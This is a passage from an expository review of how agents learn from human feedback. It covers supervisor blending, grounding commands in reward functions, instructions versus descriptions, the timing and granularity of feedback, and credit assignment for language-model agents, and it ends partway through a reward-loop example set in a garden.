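Here δ measures how much better the step turned out than the agent had predicted, and the gradient ∇πᴬ(s) converts a change of action into a change of w. The δ term moves the policy towards the exploratory action when δ is positive and away from it when δ is negative. The other term moves the policy towards the supervisor's action regardless of δ.

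Suppose the robot would carry a glass at 10 cm per second, exploration raises this to 12, and the supervisor proposes 20. With k at 0.25, the glass moves at 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 20 = 18 cm per second. Suppose also that α is 0.1 and the policy is a single number, the speed itself, so the gradient is 1. If δ is 1, the robot's own speed rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 7.5) = 0.8, to 10.8. If δ is −1, it still rises, to 10.7, so the supervisor's proposal almost entirely determines what the robot learns. With k at 0.9, the same two values of δ would change the speed by +0.28 and −0.08, so the robot's experience would determine whether its speed rises or falls.

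Rosenstein and Barto raise k, the weight on the agent's own action relative to the supervisor's, in states the agent has visited often, and lower it again in states the agent stops visiting. The agent therefore relies on its supervisor mainly where it has little experience.

The supervisor in their robot-arm experiments was a simple program that moved the joints in a straight line to the goal, which is fast but wastes effort. In simulation, the supervisor used 258 units of effort, while the learner used 228 and 229 in the examples they show after 5,000 attempts. A real arm with seven joints needed about 20 percent less effort than its supervisor after 120 attempts, although its movements took slightly longer. It did worse than the supervisor during the first 10 to 20 attempts because its own policy initially output no movement, which weakened the supervisor's commands.

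### From a command to a reward function

Some commands name a goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues turn such commands into reward functions and use a standard planning algorithm to find the actions. They worked with a simulated home in which a robot could move between coloured rooms and push chairs and bags. The designer supplied two kinds of task, going to a room and taking an object to a room, each written as a reward function with blanks. In the second, the reward is 1 if object o is in room r and 0 otherwise, where o and r are the blanks.

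Take the command "take the yellow chair to the red room":

1. A translation model estimates which kind of task the words express and which properties they mention, here yellow and red.
2. The program fills the blanks with objects and rooms that have those properties, and assigns a probability to each possible task.
3. It plans for the most probable task and starts to carry out the plan.
4. The trainer rewards or punishes each action, or does nothing. The program updates the probabilities and switches plans if another task becomes the most probable.
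5. After the session, it uses the final probabilities to retrain the translation model.

Here, the program uses the ratings mainly to work out what the command meant. The researchers assumed that the trainer would misjudge one action in ten and stay silent 70 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, a reward is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. If the program initially gave the red and blue rooms equal probability, one reward for a step that was correct only for the red room would raise that room's probability to 0.9.

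After seven training commands, the results were promising but slight. The robot understood four of the seven without ratings. The researchers attributed one of these to luck, and the other three involved only one object to move, so the robot mostly had to know the colour of the room. The only trainer was one of the researchers. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead built a system that learned the meaning of commands from demonstrations. The system linked words to reward functions rather than actions, so what it learned carried over to new surroundings and to a robot with different actions.

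A reward function built this way contains only what the command mentions. If the robot's only reward is 1 for getting the glasses into the cupboard, a plan that knocks over a vase on the way scores the same as one that doesn't. To prevent this, the owner would have to add a constraint, or the robot would have to treat her command as an incomplete account of what she wants.

Gesture commands raise a more basic problem, because the robot may first have to learn what the gesture means. Najar and Chetouani describe methods that give each signal its own policy, a probability for every action. One of these, majority voting, assigns each signal the action that was most often best in the states where the teacher used it. If the owner raised her hand in ten situations and fetching the tray was best in seven of them, a raised hand comes to mean "fetch the tray".

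### Best, acceptable or worth trying

An owner who tells a robot to "carry the glasses by hand" may mean that no other way is better, that this way is good enough, or only that the robot could try it. Metz and colleagues give instructed behaviour a value above 0 and at most 1, which can reflect these differences, but a system that sets the value to 1 assumes that the behaviour is optimal.

That assumption can keep a learner from improving on its supervisor. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002), the supervisor steers a simulated ship straight at its destination and ignores the current. The ship always arrives, but it takes 1,111 seconds, while the best route takes 536.6. A learner that took each heading as optimal would still take about 1,111 seconds, and more training would only make it copy the supervisor more exactly. The blended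 learner started from the supervisor's route and gradually approached the best one.

A mistaken instruction can also harm performance on other tasks if the agent infers a reward function from it. In the four-glasses example, using the tray is worth 0.24 more than carrying the glasses by hand. Suppose the owner tells the robot to carry them by hand because she has forgotten that she owns a tray. If the robot assumes she chose the best method, it may conclude that using the tray has some drawback for her worth at least 0.24. It might then avoid trays when it serves drinks, a task she never mentioned.

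A value below 1 avoids the false certainty but is ambiguous. Metz and colleagues describe it as a degree of optimality, for example confidence. A value of 0.6 could mean that the owner is 60 percent sure this is the best method, or that she is sure it is only 60 percent as good as the best. The robot might reasonably stick with the method in the first case but should look for a better one in the second.

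Some methods express the weaker claims more directly. Maclin and colleagues wrote advice as constraints on action values, for instance that an action is worth at least 1 when some condition holds. Such a constraint marks the action as acceptable but allows others to be better. Decision biasing suits advice that an action is merely worth trying. So does an older form of blended learning, which Rosenstein and Barto compare with their own. It multiplies the supervisor's part of the update by δ as well, so the agent moves towards the advised action only if the result was better than expected. This guards against bad advice once the agent can predict results well. Early in training its predictions are poor, so it may move away from good advice. When δ is close to zero, it learns almost nothing from the supervisor.

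An agent can also choose each time between the instruction and its own policy. In a method by Pradyot and colleagues, it follows the one with higher confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, so it will ignore good advice when its policy is confidently wrong. If the policy gives its top two actions 0.5 and 0.4, while the agent's model of the instruction gives 0.7 and 0.2, the agent follows the instruction, because the gap is 0.5 rather than 0.1.

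Recent work continues to limit how far the agent relies on its teacher, as Q-OIL does by treating interventions only as suggestions. *Dynamic Action Interpolation* (Cao, 2025) returns to mixing the expert's action with the agent's, but uses a weight that changes over time. This takes a few lines of code in any actor-critic algorithm and no extra neural networks. A likely drawback is that a weight that depends only on time can't distinguish a familiar kitchen from one the robot has never entered, whereas Rosenstein and Barto's count of visits can.

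A program that treats its teacher's input with caution still needs the teacher. In Rosenstein and Barto's experiment, a person used a mouse to guide a simulated arm that put pegs into slots, and the program could propose movements after five to ten attempts. But it had no information about which slot the person intended, and it sometimes moved the arm toward the wrong one until she nudged it. They also found that a supervisor's input could quickly undo what the program had learned from rewards.

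### Naming the action or describing what matters

The owner can tell the robot which action to take, or tell it what makes actions good or bad and let it choose. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using a model of mushroom picking. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid surface 0 and stripes −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3.

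A learner visits one or more patches, each with three different kinds, and picks one mushroom per patch. A speaker who knows all the values sees only the first patch and may make one remark. An instruction names a mushroom, which the learner takes if it is there, and otherwise the learner picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as green. If the learner will visit H patches in all, a helpful speaker chooses the remark with the highest

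U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_present is the reward the learner can expect in the first patch and U_future the average over all possible patches. The horizon H stands for the learner's autonomy, since the speaker can't help again after the first patch.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. The first patch has a spotted green, a solid green and a striped blue mushroom, and the learner always takes the most promising mushroom, breaking ties at random. A learner told "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 on the first patch but averages only 0.75 per later patch, because only a third of later patches contain that kind. A learner told "Green is worth 2" averages 2.5 on the first patch, because it can't tell the two green ones apart, but 1.29 per later patch.

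| Patches visited | Expected total with the instruction | Expected total with the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 6.36 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 possible first patches. For a single patch, instructions earned 1.75 on average, the maximum possible, and descriptions came close. The gap widened when patches held more mushrooms, because one feature rarely singles out the best of many. At long horizons, a speaker who could give either instructions or descriptions gave only descriptions, and sometimes described a feature that no mushroom in the first patch had.

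People behaved much as the model predicts. The researchers asked participants to act as guides for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The 99 people who passed the attention checks each advised 28 tourists, making 2,772 remarks in total. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, and almost all participants used both.

The researchers then tested how much different learners could learn from these remarks. A literal learner used only the stated content. The others inferred which feature values would have made the remark the most helpful choice, and differed in what they assumed about the speaker's horizon. The table gives each learner's average reward in future patches, and its regret when it went on to learn from experience. Regret is the total reward lost over 25 choices by not always picking the best mushroom.

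| Learner | Reward per future patch | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon from the remark | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Nearly all of the gain from inferring what speakers meant beyond their literal words came from instructions. For the learner that inferred the horizon, this raised the reward from an instruction by 0.42 and lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. An instruction names one mushroom, but the learner can also use it to infer which features the speaker values. Descriptions did worse because the model assumed that speakers would exaggerate for effect. Participants nearly always gave the true value, so the learner gave too little weight to accurate statements.

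Describing was unusually easy in the experiment because participants had passed a quiz on the feature values, could look them up at any time, and chose their remarks from menus. By contrast, a robot's owner may know that she wants the tray used but be unable to say what she values about trays. The learner's task was also easy because each choice involved only one step. "Glass breaks easily" would help a robot only if it could predict which of its movements might break a glass.

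Descriptions stay useful when the situation changes, as long as the speaker's preferences stay the same. Najar and Chetouani point out a different advantage of instructions given during the task, which is that the teacher can adapt them when the environment starts to behave differently. An owner who sees that the floor is wet can tell the robot to "go round by the window", even if nothing she told it in advance covered wet floors.

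### Telling the robot and moving it

A demonstration also conveys what to do without needing any earlier behaviour. It is much like a plan, but it lists the states in which the actions were taken as well as the actions themselves. Najar and Chetouani suggest that a person who steers a robot with a joystick or moves its arm by hand is in effect giving it a continuous stream of instructions, except that the robot can't decline to follow them.

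Rosenstein and Barto's parameter k determines whether the supervisor's action serves more as a demonstration or as an instruction. When k is 0, the robot executes the supervisor's action unchanged, as in a demonstration. As k rises, the action becomes advice that the robot only partly follows.

Who controls the movement affects what the robot can conclude from a failure. If the owner guides the arm through lifting a full tray, the recording shows that the arm can do it. If she says "lift the tray" and the robot drops it, the advice may have been bad, or the robot may have carried out good advice clumsily. A robot that learns only from the outcome will rate lifting the tray lower in both cases.

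Demonstrations also suit fast, continuous movement better, because instructions take time to give. Water can spill before the owner finishes saying "tilt it back".

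## Timing, granularity and target of feedback

Najar and Chetouani use timing to separate guidance from corrective feedback. By this distinction, "Tilt it back" is an instruction if the robot hears it before the water spills and a correction if it hears it afterwards, although the recommended action is the same. Within each class, signals also vary in granularity, or how much behaviour they cover, and in target, or what they are about. A rating, a correction or an instruction can cover one movement or a whole evening's work, and can concern an action or its result.

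### Which state a signal refers to

The same words can be either a correction, which applies to the state before the action, or guidance, which applies to the current state. If the owner says "use the tray" just after the robot has picked up a glass, she could mean that it should have fetched the tray first, or that it should now put this glass on the tray.

Guidance concerns the next action and a correction concerns an earlier one, so a program that accepts both has to remember recent states and work out which one the teacher means. The words "you should have" signal a correction, but people often leave them out. In one system that Najar and Chetouani describe, the teacher avoids this ambiguity by marking the beginning and end of each corrective demonstration with two fixed spoken commands.

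A teacher does not have to give feedback at the moment it refers to. She can comment on a recording days later if each comment is linked to a particular point in the recording. Timing matters least for if-then rules, because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies.

### Spreading a late signal over earlier actions

TAMER divides each rating among the actions in a fixed time window before the button press, because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.

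Suppose the designer assumes that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds from action to rating are equally likely. If the robot acts every 0.2 seconds, the window contains three actions, and each gets a third of the rating. If it acts once a second and the rating comes half a second into a new action, the window covers the last 0.3 seconds of the old action and the first 0.3 seconds of the new one, so each gets half, even though only one of them prompted the rating. Over many ratings these errors tend to even out, because the action that prompted the rating is in the window each time while the neighbouring actions vary.

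The window allows for the owner's reaction time but not for a long delay between an action and its consequence. If the robot leaves a glass at the edge of the table and the glass falls nine steps later, the mistake is far outside the window. A program that treats the owner's −1 as a reward can still assign part of it to the mistake through discounting. With γ at 0.9, the −1 counts for about −0.39 nine steps earlier. But the harmless actions in between lose even more value. To tell which action was at fault, the robot has to compare runs in which it put the glass elsewhere. The owner could make this comparison unnecessary by saying "you shouldn't have left the glass there".

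### Phases and initiative

Whether feedback comes before or after an action is separate from when it comes in the task. When a robot is halfway through clearing a table, its owner can give it a correction about how it carried the last plate or guidance on how to carry the next one.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from people and included 20. It found that developers generally train robots in several stages, often starting in simulation so that the robot has a working policy before people give feedback. The early training affects the later feedback because people can only react to behaviour the robot has already learned.

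Either the person or the system can initiate feedback. Metz and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the target, the piece of behaviour that the feedback is about, is chosen. When the system asks for feedback, the designer knows the distribution of targets, but when the person volunteers it, the targets follow the person's own distribution, which the designer doesn't know. If a robot asks for ratings at random moments, their average estimates how well it usually does, whereas the average of volunteered ratings describes only the moments that someone chose to comment on. Metz and colleagues also expect volunteered feedback to take more effort, because the person has to look out for occasions to give it.

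Coroiu and colleagues tested both arrangements in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought them the crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to one question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" One group saw the question after every third crate the robot took to the belt, while the other could open it whenever they liked.

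| | System asks (21 people) | Person volunteers (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |

The group that volunteered ratings gave fewer of them, but their ratings were more strongly related to how safe they reported feeling in a questionnaire afterwards. The estimated difference in strength was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The volunteered ratings may also have depended more on how close the robot came to hitting the participant, but the evidence for this was weak.

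The two groups reported similar mental effort, but the interval for the difference was wide enough that a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Participants who were asked for ratings gave 76 percent more of them for roughly the same reported effort, which is compatible with Metz and colleagues' view that each volunteered rating takes more effort than a requested one.

The timing of the prompts may have favoured approval, because they appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, when a close pass might have been some time ago. Coroiu and colleagues mention this and also suspect the wording of the question, since the robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone and their distance was therefore always "sufficient" in a sense. A system that asked right after each close pass might have done much better. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no ratings.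 If these were in the volunteering group, as seems likely, the comparison leaves out the people whose silence was hardest to interpret. No robot learned from the ratings, so the experiment measured how informative they were but not how much they would improve a policy.

Few researchers have looked at timing. Eight of the 20 studies in the review counted how many signals people gave, while only one evaluated when they gave them.

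### How much behaviour one signal covers

"Granularity" can refer to the length of behaviour that a signal covers or to the fineness of the signal's scale. A thumbs up for a whole evening's work is coarse in both senses, while a score from 0 to 10 for one grasp is fine-grained in both. Metz and colleagues treat the two senses as separate dimensions and call the fineness of the scale the size of the choice set.

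The effect of length has a mathematical theory. Du and colleagues began it in 2025 with tasks small enough for a program to list every state in a table. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended it to large tasks in which rewards depend on d known features of states and actions. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the learner receives one signal for each. With sum feedback, the signal is the segment's total reward plus some noise. With binary feedback, it is yes or no, and the probability of a yes rises with the total reward x:

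P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

They measure learning by regret, the total reward that the learner loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. For binary feedback, they prove that no learner can guarantee a regret below a constant multiple of

exp(H r_max / 2m) · d · √(Km)

where r_max is the largest reward possible in one step. Their own algorithm comes close to this limit when it knows how actions change the state. For an episode of 20 steps with r_max = 1, the parts of the formula that depend on m are as follows.

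| Segments per episode | exp(H r_max / 2m) | Multiplied by √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 148 | 210 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Going from one segment to four reduces the figure about 900-fold, while going from four to 20 reduces it only by a further factor of 3.3. Rating every step would require five times as many answers from the teacher as rating four segments, for a comparatively small gain. The formula describes the hardest tasks, so ordinary training with one answer per episode may go better than the first row suggests.

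With sum feedback, the number of segments m hardly affects the regret, which grows as d√(HK) up to logarithmic factors. An example shows why sum feedback differs from yes-or-no feedback. Suppose the owner values each glass in the cupboard at 1 and a wiped table at 3. A run with four glasses is worth 4, and the same run with wiping is worth 7. If she reports the totals, the robot can subtract them to learn that wiping is worth about 3, without separate feedback on the wiping. If she only answers yes or no, then under the logistic formula she says yes 98.2 percent of the time to the run worth 4 and 99.9 percent of the time to the run worth 7, so the robot would need a great many runs to notice the difference. If she judges the parts separately, she says yes to 73 percent of single glasses and 95 percent of wiped tables, and the robot soon learns which she values more.

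Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when the learner also has to discover how its actions change the state, although the regret is then higher. For binary feedback, they also considered letting the program vary segment lengths based on what happened in each episode. Equal segments gave the lowest guaranteed limit on regret, because the limit grows exponentially with segment length, so a longer segment raises it more than the shorter ones lower it. For example, splitting 20 steps into three segments of four steps and one of eight, instead of four segments of five, more than doubles the limit.

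The theory doesn't show that a designer should cut recordings at fixed time intervals, because it assumes that a person judges every segment equally reliably and only by the rewards inside it. In practice, an owner would find it hard to judge a clip that ends halfway through a grasp. She might also approve of a clip in which the robot only fetches the tray, because she knows what the tray is for.

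### How fine the scale is

A fine scale can partly make up for long segments. Sum feedback, where a person gives a total score for a segment, is in effect a very fine scale. It works about as well for a whole episode as for short pieces of one, whereas yes-or-no answers need short pieces. But to give a total for a whole episode, the person has to keep a consistent scale in mind throughout.

When several people rate the same thing, the benefit of a finer scale depends on how a program combines their answers. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, with answers on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of the other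 19 workers' answers.

One method, regularized averaging, adjusts the distribution of the available answers towards what is typical for all questions. The other trains a neural network on questions for which both groups' answers are known. The table shows how many fewer people the network needed to predict as well as averaging.

| Scale | Reduction in the number of people |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Almost none (about 17 people instead of 18) |
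| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

Averaging ignores some of the detail in a fine scale. It predicts the share of people who will answer below zero from the share of the sample who did, so −1 counts the same as −5. The network can learn that one worker is usually harsh, so a −1 from him suggests that others will be positive. On a two-point scale, −1 and −5 would both be recorded as negative, and the network would have no further detail to use.

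The same waste occurs when developers train language models on human preferences. They often ask people how much better one answer is than another, then reduce the replies to "better" or "worse" before training. Kagrecha and colleagues found that, when they used measures of error closer to this use, the network needed 29 percent fewer people on a five-point scale. The network also needs extra answers to train on, which reduces the saving to 20 percent in their worked example with 10,000 questions, or 160,000 scores instead of 200,000.

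These results come from opinions about social questions, which were not used to train an agent. The two-point and five-point answers were also converted from the 11-point ones, and people might have answered differently if they had seen only two options. The study is therefore better evidence of what a program can recover from a fine scale than of how people use one.

### What the signal is about

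Feedback can target an action, an outcome or a feature. A goal is an outcome the person wants the robot to reach. Each class of feedback can have any of the three targets, as the examples below show.

| Target | Evaluative | Corrective | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Good grip" | "You should have held it by the stem" | "Hold it by the stem" |
| Outcome | "The table looks good" | "That glass should be on the top shelf" | "Put the glasses on the top shelf" |
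| Feature | "I liked how quiet that was" | "It should have been quieter" | "Keep the noise down" |

Remarks about features apply to more situations than remarks about single actions, as in the mushroom experiment. For example, "keep the noise down" applies even to vacuum cleaners, whereas "hold it by the stem" doesn't apply to a mug.

### What the signal changes in the learner

A program can use signals about the same thing in different ways. In reinforcement learning, rewards generally determine values, values determine the policy, and the policy determines each decision. Najar and Chetouani point out that advice can enter at any of these four stages. Their table of published methods shows the following combinations.

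| Signal | Reward | Value | Policy | Single decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Corrective feedback | – | – | Yes | – |
| Guidance (a short list of actions) | – | – | – | Yes |
| Contextual instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General instructions | – | Yes | – | – |

The class of feedback does not determine where it enters the learning algorithm. A designer can choose between three points of entry if the owner will rate the robot, and between four if she will give instructions during the task. Most of the missing combinations of class and entry point probably reflect what researchers had tried by 2020 rather than what is possible. Q-OIL, a 2026 method that gives the robot a bonus for steps under human control, has since brought a form of correction in through the reward. A designer could also raise the values of a short list of suggested actions.

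The stages in the table can also overlap. Knox and Stone's method adds predicted ratings only when the agent chooses an action. Najar and Chetouani classify this as changing the policy, although it could equally count as influencing single decisions.

Where feedback enters the learning process affects which actions it influences and how long its influence lasts. Advice that enters as a reward also raises the value of the steps leading up to the advised action, and a later robot trained on the same reward function would learn from it too. With decision biasing, the robot learns only from the results of following the advice.

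A designer can also choose whether to store the advice separately from what the agent learns about the task. In what Najar and Chetouani call model-based methods, the agent builds a model of the teacher, which it can use to predict her advice when she is absent. It could also discard its model of a bad teacher without relearning the task. Advice mixed directly into the agent's values is much harder to remove.

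### Finding the right step in a long run

Attaching feedback to the right step is harder when an agent takes dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Two 2026 studies examined this problem in language-model agents. The feedback came from the environment or a model, not people, so the researchers could vary where they attached it.

A common way to train an agent is to let the model attempt a task several times, compare the final results, and give every action in an attempt the same credit or blame. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *What and When to Distill* that a typical run in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, contains about a dozen actions, of which only two or three matter. Their method, SERL, shows a copy of the model what happened after each action and calculates how likely the copy would be to choose that action with this hindsight. If hindsight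 makes the action 1.1 times as likely, the action gets up to 10 percent more credit in a successful run and somewhat less blame in a failed one. The final result still determines whether training encourages or discourages the action.

They varied what the copy could see, and compared feedback attached to every step with feedback attached to groups of steps where the situation was nearly the same. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, a simulated online store. The table gives success rates in percent.

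| Hindsight available to the copy | ALFWorld, every step | WebShop, every step | WebShop, grouped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.3 | 64.1 | – |
| Immediate response to the action | 90.0 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Next observation | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| Rest of the run | 83.1 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Immediate response and a successful run | 90.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Immediate response, a successful run and the rest of the run | 76.1 | 77.0 | 79.3 |

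More hindsight sometimes lowered success. Adding the rest of the run to the best combination lowered it by more than 14 points in ALFWorld. Li and colleagues think this is because later events have many causes, so the copy can't identify which ones the current action caused. Grouping the steps had smaller effects. It lowered WebShop success by up to 1.5 points for each source on its own, and raised it by up to 3.4 points for the sources that included a successful run. Differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

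*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the model reread a whole failed run, pick at most three turns that contributed to the failure, and write what it should have done at each. It then trains the model to act at those turns as it would have if it had been given this advice, and does not train it on the other turns. The advice counts as correction by the definition used here, although the model writes it itself.

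They tested the method on BFCL v3, where an agent must call software functions over several turns, and AppWorld, where it completes tasks through the interfaces of various apps. The table shows the average percentage success rate over four attempts.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| Final result only | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Feedback applied to the whole run | 30.8 | 9.7 |
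| Feedback after every turn | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| Feedback at the first relevant turn | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| Feedback at up to three relevant turns | 41.9 | 18.5 |

The training methods differ in more than where they apply feedback, so Yeo and colleagues also tested placement separately. They gave the untrained model the same advice either at the start of a new attempt or just before the turn it concerned, after replaying the failed run up to that turn. In BFCL v3, the advice raised success by 2.68 points at the start and 8.67 points at the relevant turn. In AppWorld, the gains were 0.44 and 2.16 points. This is better evidence that placement itself matters, though the replayed run also gave the model a concrete situation in which to apply the advice.

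SERL did well with feedback at every step, but in Yeo and colleagues' comparison, the method with feedback after every turn did little better than no training. One likely reason is that feedback in SERL adjusts only the size of each change. When feedback also sets the direction, a misplaced comment can teach the agent to abandon a good action. The per-turn feedback was also based only on each action's immediate result, so a mistake that caused trouble several turns later could easily be missed. People who supervise robots face a similar problem when they wait for progress to stall before taking over. A person who reviewed the whole run before commenting could avoid this problem, but would have to spend time watching it.

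### Effects on learning and on effort

More signals of the same kind would not make up for some poor choices. If a robot attaches its owner's corrections to the wrong state, each further correction strengthens the mistake. A robot that asks for ratings only after successful deliveries would still learn nothing about the close passes in between, however many ratings it received. Attachment and initiative therefore affect what an agent can learn, and initiative may affect the teacher's effort less than one would expect.

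The length of the behaviour being judged and the fineness of the rating scale mainly affect how many signals the teacher has to give. But if the teacher gives only a yes or no about a very long run, the robot could need so many signals that in practice it never learns. The phase of the task in which the teacher gives feedback mostly affects when the teacher has to be available.

The target of a feedback signal affects how much of what the robot learns applies to other tasks, and extra comments on single actions are a poor substitute for one remark about what matters in the task. Where the feedback enters the learning algorithm can also change what the robot learns from it, but the designer makes that choice, and it requires no extra effort from the teacher.

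## Signals that fit more than one class

An owner who tells a learning agent "Use the tray" may be correcting what it just did or guiding what it does next. Button presses can be ambiguous too, because people may press the same button for different reasons, even though the designer decides what each press does to the learner.

### Steering with a reward button

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people teach when they can only give rewards. Eighteen people played a computer game in which a character called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning and at first chose actions more or less at random. Players dragged the mouse up to reward Sophie and down to punish her, on a scale from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions presented all of these messages as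 feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

Many players tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do anyway. An object reward meant as feedback should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards did. The researchers also looked for rewards that made sense only as guidance. Sophie never needed to put an empty bowl or baking tray back on the shelf, so players had no reason to praise one for being there. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. In interviews, several players confirmed that they had meant such rewards as directions.

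The program treated every reward as an evaluation of the last action, regardless of which object the player had clicked. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs down in the wrong place, and a player gives the bowl a +1 to mean "take this next". With the game's learning rate of 0.3, the estimated value of misplacing the eggs rises by about 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays the same.

Players also seem to have used rewards as encouragement. About 70 percent of their messages were positive, and most players already favoured rewards in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought praise would work better for learning. Players also sent more messages per action as the session went on, unlike the trainers in other studies who gave less feedback over time. Many said this was because they had noticed their messages were helping.

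The researchers then added a separate guidance channel. Players could right-click an object to mark it with a yellow square, and Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action to give them time to do so. If a player marked the bowl, the program picked at random among the actions that involved the bowl. This is guidance in Najar and Chetouani's narrow sense. The table compares players who had this channel with players who could only give rewards. The reported statistics imply a total of 28 players.

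| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different situations visited | 124 | 63 |
| Share of time on fairly direct routes to the goal | 60% | 72% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but they could have two causes. The new channel gave the learner extra information, and it may also have made the rewards cleaner, because players no longer had to use them to steer the learner. In another test, which isolates the extra information, one of the researchers trained ten agents with guidance and ten without on a shortened version of the task, rating every action the same way each time. Guidance reduced the number of actions by 39 percent, from 151.5 to 92.6. With ordinary players, the reduction was 55 percent,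 so cleaner rewards may account for some of their gain, although the trainer and the task also differed.

When a later study gave players a button for encouragement, they used the reward channel less for that purpose. In 2012, Knox and colleagues instead left the channel as it was and wrote an algorithm that can use feedback intended for future actions.

### What "no" asks for

A reward means that the agent's last action was good. A punishment can mean that the action was bad, but also that the agent is now in a bad situation and should act to change it. The same researchers later built two learners that respond to this second meaning in opposite ways.

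After a punishment stronger than −0.25, the program in a new version of Sophie lowered the value of the last action as usual and then reversed that action if possible, so that Sophie put down what she had picked up or went back to where she had been. In an online experiment with 97 players, this reduced the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4, and the first success came after 165 actions instead of 209. The total number of actions needed to learn the task fell from 256 to 224, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

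The other learner was Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. If the teacher said "no" or "not quite" after an attempt, Leonardo stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps. It then stored the completed attempt as a new example of the task.

Both learners treat a rating as the start of a correction, but they supply different corrections. The owner of the table-clearing robot might give a thumbs down when it leaves a glass at the edge of the table, because she wants it to undo that action. She might give the same thumbs down when it has put away three glasses and forgotten the fourth, because she wants it to carry on. The designer's programming determines whether the robot responds by going back or by continuing.

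### Praise as a message

Even a person who uses a reward button only to judge past actions may not want the agent to collect as many rewards as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, distinguish two ways to teach with the same rewards and punishments. A teacher can use them as reinforcement, so that the learner gets the most reward by doing what the teacher wants, or as communication, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants. A child given a sweet for using the toilet might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is the right thing to do.

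They describe a learner for each kind of teaching. One maximises the discounted sum of rewards, as in Q-learning. The other considers every policy π* that the teacher might have in mind and asks how well it explains the ratings so far:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here f₁ is the rating the teacher gave for action a₁ in situation s₁, and P(π*) is the probability assigned to the policy before any ratings. In the simplest version, the learner expects a reward when its action matches π* and a punishment when it doesn't, so it interprets ratings much like Griffith and colleagues' algorithm Advise.

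#### A loop through the flowerbeds

To tell the two kinds of teaching apart, the researchers used a garden of nine tiles in a three-by-three square. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should go up, up, right and right to reach the house in the top right corner. The four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds. Suppose the owner gives +1 for each correct step, including a step out of the flowerbeds, and −1 for each step into or within them. The dog could then collect rewards by walking in a circle, much as the robot could by fetching and returning the tray:

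| Step | Move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +1 |
| 2 | Up the path | +1 |
| 3 | Right along the path | +1 |
| 4 | Down into the flowerbeds | −1 |
| 5 | Down to another flowerbed | −1 |
| 6 | Left, back to the start | +1 |

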